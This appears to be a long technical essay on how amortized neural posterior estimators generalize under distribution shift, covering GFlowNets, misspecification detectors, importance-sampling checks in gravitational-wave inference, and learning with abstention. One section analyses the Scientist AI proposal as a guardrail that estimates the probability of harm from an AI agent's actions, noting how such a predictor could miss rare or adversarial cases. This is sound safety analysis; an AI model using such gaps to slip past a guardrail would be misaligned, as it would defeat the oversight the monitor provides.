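Some researchers train one network on families of models, so that a scientist can change the model without training a new one. *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling* (Huang, Schumacher and colleagues, 2026) does this for models of decision-making, which explain choices and response times by the gradual accumulation of evidence. Its network, CogFormerV2, takes a description of the model along with the data. The description specifies which parameters to estimate, which to fix, and which experimental conditions affect each one. The three model families CogFormerV2 covers allow about 14.6 billion configurations.

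Training took about a day on one GPU and used 192 million simulated datasets, so at most 1.3% of the configurations appeared in training. The posteriors were still accurate and well calibrated on 1,000 randomly chosen configurations. This is good evidence that the network can handle new combinations of familiar parts.

The network did much worse on data from a new family of models, the linear ballistic accumulator, which describes the accumulation of evidence differently from the three training families. It recovered some of the parameters, but its posteriors were miscalibrated. Huang and colleagues then trained it on another 12.8 million simulations, which mostly corrected the calibration. In their main example, the typical error fell from 0.228 to 0.171 on a normalized scale. Across several designs, the typical error was 0.134, compared with 0.076 for networks trained on one design each.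 Accuracy on the original families hardly changed. The fine-tuning worked by bringing the new family into the training distribution, so it supports wider training as a method. It also shows that the original training, though broad, did not cover a related model.

*Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference* (Ko and Domke, 2026) describes a network whose input is a model written as a list of factors, one for the prior and one for the likelihood of each observation. Each factor has a type, such as Gaussian or Student-t, and numerical parameters. The network converts the factors to a common format, applies attention across them, sums them, and turns the sum into a Gaussian posterior.

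The design imitates exact inference in models like the Gaussian example. There the prior N(0, 1) contributes a precision (the inverse of the variance) of 1 and a precision-weighted mean of 0, while a measurement x contributes 1 and x. The sums are 2 and x, which give the posterior N(x/2, 1/2). If the prior becomes N(3, 1), it contributes 1 and 3, and the sums give N((x + 3)/2, 1/2), the correct posterior after the shift. A user who knows the new prior can enter it, and the network may return the right posterior without retraining.

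Ko and Domke trained a single network on problems with up to 16 unknowns and 256 observations. They report that it extrapolates to problems with more observations than those in training. They also report that it matches much longer runs of MCMC and variational inference once importance sampling has reweighted its samples using the exact prior and likelihood. A new type of likelihood requires training a small additional component. Users can at least see this limit, because they cannot enter a type of likelihood for which the network has no component. The method also excludes the many simulators whose likelihood nobody can write down.

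### What a wider distribution costs

The simplest objection is that data can still fall outside a wider training distribution. In the Gaussian example, drawing the prior mean at random replaced N(0, 1) with N(0, 10). This was enough for a shift to N(3, 1), but for N(30, 1) the largest prior ratio is more than 10²². Researchers can only include the departures they think of, and even a close relative of the training models can fall outside the training distribution, as the linear ballistic accumulator does.

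A network that covers more problems may also be less accurate on each. Nagler notes that the best weights for small tables differ from the best weights for large ones, so training on all sizes produces a compromise. Huang and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy by comparing CogFormerV2 with networks trained on a single configuration with the same amount of compute. CogFormerV2's typical error was 9% to 17% higher, depending on the family, and its calibration was slightly worse in two of the three families. This loss is small for a network that covers 14.6 billion configurations, but it would be harder to accept for a scientist who needs only one, and it may grow as researchers add models that have less in common.

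Finally, a wider prior changes the posterior that the network approximates. If the parameters in the Gaussian example still follow N(0, 1), a perfect network trained on N(0, 10) returns intervals that are 35% wider than necessary. Its average model error is 0.26 nats, while a perfect network trained on the right prior would have none. This error shrinks as the data become more informative, and is only 0.004 nats with 100 measurements per dataset. But a prior shift also does less damage when each dataset is large. With small datasets, a wider prior gives more protection against a shift but adds more error if the shift never happens.

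Researchers face the same choice when they widen the simulator. *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation* (Huang, Lee and He, 2026) studies small clinical trials that borrow information from an earlier group of patients. Borrowing makes the estimates more precise if the groups are comparable and biases them if they are not. The researchers trained a network on simulated pairs of groups with several kinds of mismatch, including differences in the patients themselves and in the outcomes of similar patients. In the harder cases where outcomes had drifted, the network's bias was up to about five times smaller than that of the best classical method.

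They also point out that the network approximates the Bayesian answer for the training simulator, and only for data that the simulator can produce. The mix of simulated scenarios therefore acts as a prior on how comparable two groups are. A network trained mostly on well-matched pairs would borrow more from the same older group than one trained mostly on mismatched pairs, and running a large number of simulations would not show which network is right.

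Giving the network a description of the model, as Ko and Domke do, avoids this change in the posterior. A user who specifies N(0, 1) gets an approximation to the posterior under N(0, 1), even though the network was trained on many other priors. But the user has to know which prior and likelihood apply. If the description is wrong, even a perfect network returns the posterior for the wrong model.

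## The view that synthetic training makes generalization a matter of compute

Widening the prior brings unusual data into training, but it also changes the posterior that the network approximates. A researcher who can evaluate the prior and the likelihood can instead train on unusual data without changing the posterior. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) rely on this approach in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, where they propose the Scientist AI, a system that would estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. They argue that computing power, not the supply of data, would limit how closely such a system approximates its target.

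### Training on data the simulator never produces

NPE trains on a measurement only as often as the simulator produces it. The loss of a generative flow network (GFlowNet) has no such restriction. In the Gaussian example it would be

[log Z(x) + log q(θ|x) − log p(θ)p(x|θ)]²,

where Z(x) is a learned estimate of the evidence p(x). As before, the loss is zero for every θ only if q is the exact posterior. The researcher can evaluate it at any x and θ, including values that the simulator would almost never produce.

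At x = 10, the clipped network gives a posterior mean of 2 instead of 5. NPE training hardly penalizes this mistake because such measurements are so rare. The GFlowNet loss can penalize it, because the researcher can choose to train at x = 10. The loss there is at least 81 for at least one of θ = 2 and θ = 5, whatever value the network has learned for Z(10). If the researcher draws x from N(0, 100), about a third of the training measurements lie beyond ±10, and the target is still N(x/2, 1/2) because the prior over θ has not changed.

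The method needs no examples of correct answers, so the researcher can generate new training points as long as the computing budget lasts. Bengio and colleagues contrast this with networks that imitate human answers, whose accuracy depends on how many answers are available. Real observations still determine the posterior, and more of them would make it more informative. But Bengio and colleagues argue that, for a fixed set of observations, a larger network and more training bring the output closer to the posterior. They call the remaining error "computational uncertainty".

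The Scientist AI proposal uses the game of Go as an example. The rules fit on one page of code, but playing well takes a large network. AlphaGo surpassed human players by training on games generated from the rules, which gave it more varied examples than human games could. The Scientist AI would similarly separate a world model from an inference machine. The world model would propose theories that explain the observations and weight each by its prior times its likelihood, with the prior halving for every extra bit needed to write the theory down. The inference machine, an amortized inference network, would answer questions by averaging over these theories. It could train on synthetic data generated from them, including situations that are rare in real data but important for safety.

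### Why compute may not be enough

The argument requires a loss that the researcher can evaluate, which rules out many scientific simulators. This requirement is also hard to meet for the Scientist AI, because the likelihood of the observations under a theory usually involves a sum over everything the theory leaves unstated, which nobody can compute exactly. Bengio and colleagues suggest estimating the sum with the inference machine itself. They expect the estimate to be too low for theories that take a lot of compute to use, so the system would favour chemistry over quantum physics for large molecules. They consider this sensible because human scientists do the same. But the training target then also depends on the computing budget and equals the true posterior only in the limit.

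Training can also miss part of the posterior. In the ball-throwing example, a low throw and a high throw both reach 13 metres. Suppose each accounts for half the posterior probability, but the network proposes only the low throw. Its density there is twice what it should be. If it has also learned a value for Z that is half the true evidence, the two errors cancel and the loss is zero at every angle it proposes, so a GFlowNet trained only on its own proposals would not correct the mistake. Drawing some training angles from the prior solves the problem for one parameter, but in a large space of theories a random draw is unlikely to find the missing peak.

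Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a system can't be guaranteed to find every good theory unless it tries them all. They propose giving the system all existing scientific theories as candidates, so that it at least doesn't overlook any of those. They note that researchers have so far used these methods only for theories in narrow domains, with networks much smaller than those of leading AI systems.

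Finally, some questions have no correct answer for training to converge to. If a question conditions on an event with probability zero under the model, the conditional probability is undefined and any answer minimizes the loss. The proposed remedy is to avoid such questions.

### From generalization to optimization

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the proposal into a partly formal argument. Its predictor takes a context c and a statement s and returns a probability Q(s|c). The target P(s|c) is the statement's posterior probability, given a fixed set of observations and a broad prior over causal models of the world. Most of the observations record that somebody said something, so the system can treat "this website claims the Earth is flat" as a fact and "the Earth is flat" as a hypothesis with very low probability.

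They require an objective J(Q) that is zero if Q equals P on every query and positive otherwise, so that the posterior is its unique minimum. With such an objective, they write, "the classical train-to-deployment generalization problem is turned into an optimization question". They reason that P is both the target of training and the standard used in their safety theorem to evaluate what happens in deployment. More compute brings Q closer to P, and therefore brings the system closer to that standard.

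This argument covers only the network error. As for the model error, they say their theorems don't establish whether P recognizes the relevant hazards. They deal with misspecification mainly by assuming that the prior includes at least one correct causal model and that the mechanisms governing future events have already operated in the past. They consider the first assumption plausible because the prior covers programs of any length.

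### The accuracy argument

A unique minimum does not ensure that training reaches it. As Olischläger and colleagues showed for NPE, a network can get stuck while still ignoring a parameter. Nor does it determine where the remaining errors are. Bengio and colleagues cover both points with an assumption, number 4.13 in their paper. Let λ be the distribution of queries that the system receives in deployment, and let Qₜ be the network after t steps of training. They assume that there is a sequence of tolerances δₜ, shrinking to zero, such that

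λ(|Qₜ − P| > δₜ) → 0.

As training continues, the share of deployment queries on which the network's error exceeds the tolerance approaches zero, even though the tolerance becomes stricter.

They use this to prove Proposition 4.14, that confident mistakes become rare. They define a confident mistake relative to a level ρ. For ρ = 0.1, it is a query on which Q is above 0.95 while P is below 0.9, or Q is below 0.05 while P is above 0.1.

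1. On any such query, Q and P differ by more than 0.05, or ρ/2 in general.
2. Once δₜ has fallen below 0.05, every query with a difference above 0.05 also has a difference above δₜ. By the assumption, the share of these queries goes to zero.

The proof is valid, but it adds little to the assumption that the network is nearly right on almost all deployment queries. That assumption already implies that the network is confidently wrong on almost none of them.

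The proposition also allows for exceptions. In Remark 4.15, Bengio and colleagues say that after any finite amount of training there may be rare queries on which the network is overconfident. They compare this to a well-established scientific theory that fails in an experiment under previously untested conditions.

### Training queries and deployment queries

Bengio and colleagues assume out-of-distribution generalization when they assume that the network converges over the deployment distribution λ. Training minimizes an average loss over queries drawn from some training distribution π, and they do not derive convergence over λ from convergence over π.

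With unlimited compute and perfect optimization, generalization is an optimization question, and this is fairly easy to show. Suppose that π gives every possible query a positive probability, however small, that training drives J to zero, and that a small loss on a query means an answer close to P. A query with probability π₀ contributes π₀ times its loss to J, so its loss is at most J/π₀, which also goes to zero. The network therefore converges to P on every query, and so over any fixed deployment distribution.

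With a finite budget, the result depends on how small π₀ is. Suppose that one kind of query makes up one in a billion training queries but 1% of deployment queries, and that the loss is the squared difference between Q and P. An error of 0.9 on every such query adds less than one billionth to J, and training would need about a billion queries to include one of them. The density ratio is ten million, so a bound based on it would be useless until J was extremely small.

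A researcher who anticipates such queries can generate them deliberately, which takes much less compute, but this is another form of wider training and has the same limit. Training also cannot cover every query. There are 10⁴⁰⁰ strings of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, and although most are meaningless, no training run could include more than a tiny fraction of the meaningful ones. On the rest, the network's answer depends on how it generalizes from its training queries. More compute allows training on more queries, but the amount needed for a given accuracy in deployment depends on the shift, and the theory does not specify that amount.

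The derivation also requires the deployment distribution to stay fixed while the network improves. An attacker who studies each new version of the network and searches for its mistakes would violate this condition. Bengio and colleagues exclude adversarial queries from their argument, although they expect the design to resist some attacks.

### Abstention, margins and explanations

Bengio and colleagues give several replies to the worry about finite compute, one of which is that the system can abstain. It can answer "true" when Q is close to 1, "false" when Q is close to 0 and "unknown" otherwise, and a guardrail can withhold answers that might lead to harm.

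They also recommend conservative margins. Suppose an AI agent may take an action only if the true probability of harm is below 5%, and the predictor's error is at most 2 percentage points. Approving the action only when the predicted probability is below 3% then ensures that the true probability is below 5%. This rule works whenever the error stays within the margin, but the assumption only ensures that it does for most queries. If 1% of proposed actions are harmful and the error exceeds the margin on exactly those, the predictor is within the margin 99% of the time and may still approve every harmful action.

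To reduce this risk, they require training to give safety-related queries at least a fixed share of the total weight. If the share is 10% and J is 0.001, the average loss on these queries is at most 0.01. This guarantee is useful, but it applies only to the average over the safety queries in training, which may differ from those in deployment. Choosing the margin is also difficult, because it requires a bound on the distance between Q and a posterior that nobody can compute. They leave measuring this computational uncertainty to future work.

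A third reply is to use more compute on each query. A second learned component, the Explainer, proposes statements that might help answer the query, much as a sketch of a proof can raise one's confidence in a conjecture. The predictor estimates how likely each statement is to be true, and the system averages its answer over several such sets of statements. This could help with an unfamiliar query that breaks down into familiar ones. But the probabilities of the intermediate statements come from the same network, so averaging doesn't correct a mistake that the network makes consistently. Under the 2025 proposal, the system could also reject a suspicious query or train on new synthetic examples related to it before answering.

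The 2026 paper's safety theorem applies even if the network hasn't converged. It covers harms that require many coordinated mistakes. Under the theorem, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if such predictors are rare among those with a similar loss and training doesn't favour them. To illustrate how rare they might be, Bengio and colleagues imagine a chatbot that harms 100 users, which requires the guardrail to miss 100 warning signs for each user. If 1% of predictors make any given mistake and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence. Independence is particularly doubtful for out-of-distribution data, where one flaw can cause many errors in the same direction. For instance, the clipped network underestimates θ for every measurement above 4.

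They list many open problems. The accuracy claims hold only in the limit of unlimited data and compute, with no corrections for finite amounts. The assumption that the network will interpret statements as intended rests on informal arguments and needs empirical tests. They give requirements for converting raw text into observations but no finished algorithm, and they leave efficient approximation of the posterior to future work. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from the nonprofit where Bengio leads this research, likewise describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

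### Experiments with hidden states

Whether a network generalizes to cases it wasn't trained on is partly an empirical question. Two 2024 studies tested this for GFlowNets, which the 2025 proposal relies on heavily, by hiding part of the space during training. The hidden part stands in for the queries that a finite budget would leave out.

In *On Generalization for Generative Flow Networks*, Krichel, Malkin and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a two-dimensional grid. Each network starts in one corner and at each step either increases one coordinate by 1 or stops. The reward is about 1 in nine regions and 0.001 elsewhere, and a perfect network stops at each cell with probability proportional to that cell's reward. They hid randomly chosen cells by leaving out the loss for every path through them, and tracked the distance between the learned distribution and the true one. They also studied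 cells reachable only by paths longer than those in training.

They compared two training losses. Trajectory balance scores a whole path at once, as in the formula above, while detailed balance checks each step separately. Networks trained with detailed balance were marginally better at reconstructing the hidden rewards, so the choice of loss had a small effect on generalization even though both losses are minimized by the correct distribution.

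Krichel and colleagues also prove a bound for a network that trains on its own proposals. Let ε be its average loss on these proposals and M the largest possible loss. The average loss on paths drawn from the correct distribution is then at most

ε + M ε^(1/4)/√2.

The fourth root makes this bound weak. If M is 100 and ε is 0.0001, the bound is about 7, and reducing it to 0.1 would require ε to be about 4 × 10⁻¹². The theorem also assumes Z is known. That assumption rules out the failure in the ball-throwing example, where a wrong value of Z hid the missing peak. With the correct Z, the loss would have been (log 2)², or about 0.48, at every angle the network proposed.

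Atanackovic and Emmanuel Bengio (2024) ran a larger set of tests in *Investigating Generalization Behaviours of Generative Flow Networks*. Their main environment contains all 72,296 graphs with up to seven nodes, where each node has one of two colours. This is few enough to compute the network's distribution exactly in about ten seconds. They used three reward functions. The easiest depends on how many nodes have each colour, the next on whether nodes have an even number of neighbours of the opposite colour, and the hardest on whether the graph contains certain tightly connected groups.

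To make the test demanding, they picked random graphs with at least six nodes and hid each one along with every graph that can be built from it, so the network couldn't learn about a hidden graph from those larger graphs. In some experiments they trained networks directly on the correct probabilities of each construction step, which separates the difficulty of learning the function from the difficulty of GFlowNet training. They computed these probabilities from all the graphs, so some information about the hidden graphs leaked into training. They accepted this because they wanted to know how hard the functions are to learn, but it makes these experiments weaker evidence about unseen data.

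Atanackovic and Bengio conclude that the functions a GFlowNet learns have a structure that helps it generalize, which supports the hope that a network can be accurate on cases it hasn't visited. But they also found that GFlowNets are sensitive to training on a fixed collection of objects, or on objects drawn from a distribution other than the network's own, although the rewards the networks implicitly learned were robust to such changes. The case for synthetic training depends on being able to choose training points anywhere without changing the target. In these experiments the target stayed the same, but the choice of training points still affected how well a finite network approximated it.

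## The view that each new dataset must be checked

Most of the guarantees so far concern averages over many datasets, but a scientist usually wants to know whether the network's posterior for one particular dataset is right. Researchers who think each new dataset must be checked accept that training guarantees little about unusual data. They run the network on every dataset, check each result, and use a slower method for the datasets that fail. If few datasets fail, this approach keeps most of the speed of amortized inference.

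The available checks depend on the model. A researcher who has only a simulator can test whether a dataset resembles the training data. If the likelihood can be evaluated, the researcher can also test the posterior itself.

### Comparing a dataset with the simulations

Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, look for unusual data by checking the output of the summary network. In an ordinary network the summaries can have any distribution, so it is hard to say which values are unusual. They therefore train the network to produce summaries that follow a known distribution.

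1. Add a penalty to the NPE loss that pushes the summaries of simulated datasets towards a standard Gaussian distribution.
2. After training, compute the summaries of the observed datasets and of a large set of fresh simulations, and measure the distance between the two sets.
3. Simulate many groups of datasets, each as large as the observed group, and measure their distances in the same way. The threshold is the value that 95% of them stay below.
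4. Raise an alarm if the observed distance exceeds the threshold.

The distance, also used for the penalty, is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For two distributions P and Q,

MMD² = E[k(z, z′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(z, y)],

where z and z′ are independent draws from P, y and y′ are independent draws from Q, and k is a similarity score that is high for nearby points and close to zero for distant ones. If P and Q are the same, points are as similar across the two sets as within them, and the terms cancel.

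In theory the penalty does not reduce accuracy, because it reshapes the summaries without removing information. It may make training harder in practice, but Schmitt and colleagues found that the posteriors remained good.

The method also works for a single dataset, though with less power. In the Gaussian example, with the measurement x as its own summary, the method flags x when it is outside ±2.8. This would catch 56% of measurements after the shift to N(3, 1), and 38% if the real noise had variance 9. The rest look like ordinary training data. For example, a measurement of 2.5 is not flagged, although with a noise variance of 9 the correct posterior mean is 0.25 and the nominal one is 1.25.

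### Errors that the summaries hide

In their first experiment, Schmitt and colleagues inferred the two means of a two-dimensional Gaussian from 100 observations per dataset. A network with two summaries detected changes in the prior but not a change in the noise variance or contamination with non-Gaussian noise. This is because two summaries are just enough to record the two sample means. If the noise variance rises from 1 to 9, the variance of each sample mean across datasets rises only from 1.01 to 1.09.

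A network with four summaries detected all the changes, but its posterior means were then further from the exact nominal ones. The smaller network had stayed fairly accurate under the changes it missed. As with the compatibility condition, additional summaries can reveal that the simulator is wrong but also give the network unfamiliar inputs.

Some differences between the simulator and reality are undetectable even with unlimited data. Suppose the simulator produces two measurements of the same quantity with noise variance 2 each, while the real variances are 1 and 3. The average has the same distribution in both cases, so a detector that uses only the average cannot distinguish them. The harm is limited because intervals based on the average keep their coverage. But a researcher who knew the real variances could give the first measurement three times the weight of the second and reduce the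 variance of the estimate from 1 to 0.75.

Schmitt and colleagues also tested whether the summary distance reflects the error in the network's posterior. They measured this error as the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the network's posterior and the posterior from a long MCMC run under the same model. For the test, they used a model of decision-making and replaced 10% of the simulated response times with very fast guesses, very slow responses or a mixture of both.

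| Contamination | Median posterior error | Summary distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Slow responses | 0.55 | 1.18 |
| Fast and slow | 1.90 | 2.33 |
| Fast guesses | 2.66 | 2.68 |

The two measures rise together in this experiment, but not in another one, where a network inferred handwriting style from images of digits. The network had trained on the digits 0 to 4 and received each digit's label along with its image. For familiar digits in extreme styles, the distance was 0.165 and the typical error in the inferred style was 0.896. For the unfamiliar digit 9, the distance was larger, at 2.470, but the error was smaller, at 0.693. The distance is therefore useful for detecting a shift, but not for ranking different kinds of shift by how much error they cause.

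Passing the check may also be only weak evidence that the simulator is accurate. Schmitt and colleagues removed one component at a time from a model of the early COVID-19 epidemic in Germany and tested whether a detector caught the omission. With five time series per test, it almost always did. With one, it detected the omission 99.8% of the time when the model of government interventions was missing, 79% when the model of case reporting was missing, and 63% when the simulator left out people who carry the virus before they fall ill.

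The real German data from March and April 2020 passed the test easily, and Schmitt and colleagues concluded that the full model was well specified for this period. This conclusion is too strong because Germany provides only one time series, and with one series the test misses the lack of carriers 37% of the time.

### Checking the posterior with importance sampling

When the likelihood is available, a researcher can compare the network's density with prior times likelihood at the observed dataset. Importance sampling does this by giving each sample θ from the network the weight

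w = p(x|θ)p(θ)/q(θ|x).

If the network is exact, every weight equals the evidence p(x). Otherwise the weights vary, and applying them corrects the samples by counting some parameter values more than others. The effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw², as in weighted conformal prediction. Dividing it by the number of samples gives the sample efficiency, which is 100% when all the weights are equal.

For example, the clipped network's posterior stops moving beyond x = 4, so at x = 6 it returns N(2, 1/2), while the nominal posterior is N(3, 1/2). Dividing the nominal density by the network's gives each sample a weight proportional to exp(2θ − 5). A sample at θ = 1 gets a weight of 0.05, one at 2 gets 0.37, one at 3 gets 2.7 and one at 4 gets 20. With many samples, the weighting moves the average from 2 to the nominal mean of 3. The efficiency is exp(−2), or 13.5%, so 10,000 samples from the network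 are equivalent to about 1,350 from the nominal posterior.

The efficiency falls quickly for larger measurements, to 0.03% at x = 8 and about 1 in 66 million at x = 10. Among 10,000 samples at x = 10, the largest would typically be about 4.7, so no reweighting could produce the nominal mean of 5. The researcher would still notice the failure, because a handful of samples would have nearly all the weight.

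The method works much better when the network's posterior is too wide than when it is too narrow. If the network in the Gaussian example gives the right mean but twice the correct variance, the efficiency is 87%. If it gives less than half the correct variance, the weights have infinite variance, because samples from the network rarely fall in the tails, where the weights are largest.

### Gravitational-wave astronomy

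*Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference* (Dax, Green and colleagues, 2022) applied this check to 42 black hole mergers. Its network, DINGO, infers properties such as the masses, spins, distance and sky position of the two black holes. The likelihood can be evaluated, but each evaluation requires a simulated waveform. With the slowest waveform model, standard samplers would take several months per event. DINGO with importance sampling took about 10 hours, most of it spent simulating waveforms for 100,000 samples.

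The median efficiency was 10.9% with one waveform model and 4.4% with the one that takes more compute. These numbers are better than they look, because the effects of small errors in many parameters multiply. The network infers 14 parameters, and if its errors were independent, a total efficiency of 10.9% would correspond to about 85% per parameter. An error of 0.4 standard deviations in a parameter's posterior mean would be enough to lower its efficiency to that level. A fixed efficiency threshold is therefore stricter when there are more parameters to infer.

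Dax and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence, to compare their results for the event GW151012 with a separate MCMC run. For the parameter with the largest discrepancy, the divergence was 0.053 nats before reweighting and 0.002 nats afterwards, close to the level at which astronomers treat posteriors as indistinguishable.

Low efficiency often coincided with a known problem in the data. For GW200129, the efficiency was 0.1% with one waveform model and 0.4% with the other. The detector had recorded a glitch during this event, and both waveform models may describe the signal poorly. On a stretch of data with a glitch and no signal, the efficiency was about 0.001%. But low efficiency can have other causes. The network also performed poorly for masses near the lower limit of its prior, and Dax and colleagues suggest training on a wider range.

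They also found that the network often returned the prior for the phase of the wave, much like a network stuck in training. This had little effect on the other parameters but greatly reduced the efficiency. They solved the problem by drawing the phase from the likelihood, evaluated on a grid of 5,001 values.

Detector noise drifts during an observing run, so a network trained on early noise gradually faces a distribution shift. In *Adapting to noise distribution shifts in flow-based gravitational-wave inference*, Wildberger, Dax and colleagues (2022) trained networks on noise from the start of a run, on noise from the whole run and on synthetic noise. They used importance sampling to produce reference posteriors, with a median efficiency of 36.8% over 37 events, using a simpler waveform model and a narrower range of masses. In 2025 members of the same group published a version for merging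 neutron stars that runs inference in about a second, and *BilbyFlow* (2026) provides user-friendly neural posterior estimation for gravitational-wave astronomers.

### When good weights mislead

Importance sampling evaluates the posterior only at the points the network samples. In the ball-throwing example, suppose the low throw and the high throw each have half the posterior probability, but the network gives the high throw only 0.1%. If the network is otherwise exact, the true efficiency is 0.4%. But with 1,000 samples, there is a 37% chance that none is a high throw. In that case, all the weights are equal and the measured efficiency is 100%.

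With 10,000 samples, the chance of missing the high throw falls to about 1 in 20,000. If the network assigned it zero probability, more samples would not help. The estimated evidence would then be half the true value, and a researcher could discover this only by comparing it with an independent estimate.

Dax and colleagues reply that NPE training discourages this mistake. The training loss becomes infinite if the network gives zero density to parameters that could have produced the data, so networks tend to cover the whole posterior. This is an advantage over methods that minimize the reverse KL divergence. But giving the high throw a probability of 0.1% adds only 2.8 nats to the loss on that dataset, and almost nothing to the average loss if such datasets are rare. Training therefore discourages the mistake least on unusual data, which most need checking.

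They also compared evidence estimates. For GW151012, DINGO gave a log evidence of −16412.88, and a standard sampler gave −16412.73 with an uncertainty of 0.09. To investigate the difference, they fitted a new density to a million samples from the standard sampler and used it for importance sampling, which gave −16412.89, close to DINGO's estimate. They note that the two methods are not fully independent, but this comparison would probably have exposed a large missing peak.

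Even perfect importance sampling measures only the network's error, because the weights are computed from the assumed prior and likelihood. If the simulator is wrong but the network returns the exact nominal posterior, the efficiency is still 100%. The correction can even make the answer worse. When the real noise has variance 9, the clipped network happens to be closer to the correct answer at x = 6 than the nominal posterior is, so importance sampling moves the estimate away from the correct answer. The glitches in the gravitational-wave data caused low efficiencies because the network handled them differently from the assumed likelihood, and a network that extrapolated perfectly would have given no warning.

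### From the network to MCMC

In *Amortized Bayesian Workflow* (2024), Li, Vehtari and colleagues combine the two kinds of check and add a fallback. They first test the network on fresh simulations, then process each observed dataset as follows.

1. Compute the distance of its summaries from the average training summaries, taking their variances and correlations into account. Accept the network's posterior if this distance, called the Mahalanobis distance, is below the 95th percentile of the training distances.
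2. Otherwise, apply Pareto-smoothed importance sampling, which fits a curve to the largest weights and replaces them with more stable values. The fit also estimates a number k that describes how heavy the tail of the weights is. Accept the corrected samples if k is at most 0.7, since above this value the number of samples needed quickly becomes impractical.
3. Otherwise, run 2,048 short MCMC chains that start from the network's samples, and accept the result if the chains agree with one another.

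They tested the workflow on four problems. The first is to estimate the distribution of extreme values from simulated data, with a prior twice as wide in deployment as in training. The second is a regression with yes-or-no outcomes, also on simulated data but without a shift. The other two use real data, one from 8,526 experiments on perception in mice and the other from 15,000 people who took an online test of implicit associations.

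| Problem | Network accepted | Corrected by weighting | MCMC accepted | Unresolved | Total time | MCMC for all (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme values | 52.3% | 35.7% | 8.7% | 3.3% | 15 min | 85 min |
| Regression | 95.2% | 4.3% | 0.6% | 0% | 5 min | 688 min |
| Mouse perception | 84.6% | 14.3% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 37 min | 2,217 min |
| Human decisions | 90.0% | 5.5% | 3.7% | 0.8% | 659 min | 11,594 min |

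In the regression problem, the first check rejected 4.8% of the datasets, close to the 5% expected without a shift. It rejected 15.4% of the mouse datasets and 10.0% of the human ones, so the real data differed from the simulations. The whole workflow took half a day instead of about 10 days.

The weak point is the first check, which measures how unusual the data are, not whether the posterior is accurate. Li and colleagues found that the posteriors it accepted were mostly good but less accurate than the corrected ones, and that some datasets close to the training average still had poor posteriors. They recommend using importance sampling on every dataset when accuracy matters. This would be practical in their experiments. In the decision problem, importance sampling took about 1.9 seconds per dataset, so checking the 13,498 accepted datasets would add about seven hours, plus some MCMC time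 for those that fail. Running MCMC on every dataset would take about eight days.

If the likelihood is unavailable, the researcher cannot fall back on importance sampling or ordinary MCMC. Li and colleagues mention a diagnostic that trains a classifier to distinguish parameters drawn from the network's posterior from those used to simulate the data. It requires only simulations, but the classifier learns from the same training distribution as the network, so it too must extrapolate on unusual data. Kühmichel and colleagues point to methods that adapt the network to the flagged dataset, though this takes more computation. Otherwise, the researcher can decline to report a posterior.

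### Learning with the option to abstain

Computer scientists have studied what a learner can guarantee if it may decline to answer. In 2020 Goldwasser and colleagues proved a guarantee for classification that holds for any deployment inputs, even ones an adversary chooses. The learner receives labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled deployment inputs.

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled examples.
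2. Search for another classifier in the same class that agrees with h on the training examples but disagrees with it on as many deployment inputs as possible.
3. Abstain wherever the two disagree.
4. Repeat on the remaining inputs until no such classifier disagrees with h on more than a small share of them.

The argument assumes that some classifier in the class is always right, in training and in deployment. That classifier agrees with h on the training examples, so the search could have found it. When the search stops, the always-right classifier can disagree with h on only a small share of the remaining inputs, so h is wrong on at most that share. The learner also rarely abstains on data like the training data, because classifiers that agree on many training examples usually agree on new ones from the same distribution. With n training examples and n deployment inputs, the error rate and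 this abstention rate are both at most about √(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, where d measures the complexity of the class.

This approach turns the statisticians' argument about identical losses into an algorithm. In the Gaussian example, the clipped posterior mean and the line x/2 agree between −4 and 4 and differ outside that range. A learner with both functions as candidates would abstain on any measurement outside ±4. Such measurements make up 0.5% of the training distribution but 24% of the data after a shift to N(3, 1). The guarantee limits mistakes but not how often the learner abstains after a large shift.

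The theorem requires the correct answer to be the same function of the input in training and deployment. The nominal posterior meets this requirement whatever has shifted, so the theorem fits the network error. It does not cover model error, because the correct posterior can be a different function of the input in deployment.

The other assumptions are harder to meet. The training labels must be free of noise, but a simulated parameter is a single random draw from the posterior, so even the best rule for deciding whether θ is positive is wrong 25% of the time in the Gaussian example. Goldwasser and colleagues have weaker results for imperfect classifiers. The search for the most damaging disagreement is computationally hard for many classes of classifiers. A large neural network can also fit the training data in so many ways that the learner might abstain on almost everything unfamiliar.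 Researchers can instead train several networks and look for disagreement among them, but networks with the same architecture and training data may all make the same mistake.

### Certifying a batch of datasets

In 2023 Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan proposed testable learning with distribution shift. The learner examines the whole batch of deployment inputs and either accepts it, with a guarantee of low error, or rejects it. If the inputs follow the training distribution, the learner must accept the batch with high probability.

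One of their methods compares moments, which are averages of powers of the inputs. The clipped network shows why this can work. Its error at x is at most x⁴/1024 nats, with equality at x = ±8. The average of x⁴ over the training distribution is 12. If it is also 12 in deployment, the average error there is at most 12/1024, or about 0.012 nats, however else the distribution has changed. After the shift to N(3, 1), the average of x⁴ is 201, so the bound rises to 0.20 nats, while the actual error is 0.07 nats.

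This calculation uses the clipped network's error function, which nobody knows for a real network. Klivans and colleagues avoid the problem by studying classes of functions that simple polynomials can bound closely from above and below, such as classifiers with a flat boundary. They assume that the training inputs are Gaussian or uniform over binary vectors, but assume nothing about the deployment inputs. The original tests could reject a batch because of a tiny shift, but in 2024 Goel and colleagues developed versions that tolerate moderate shifts.

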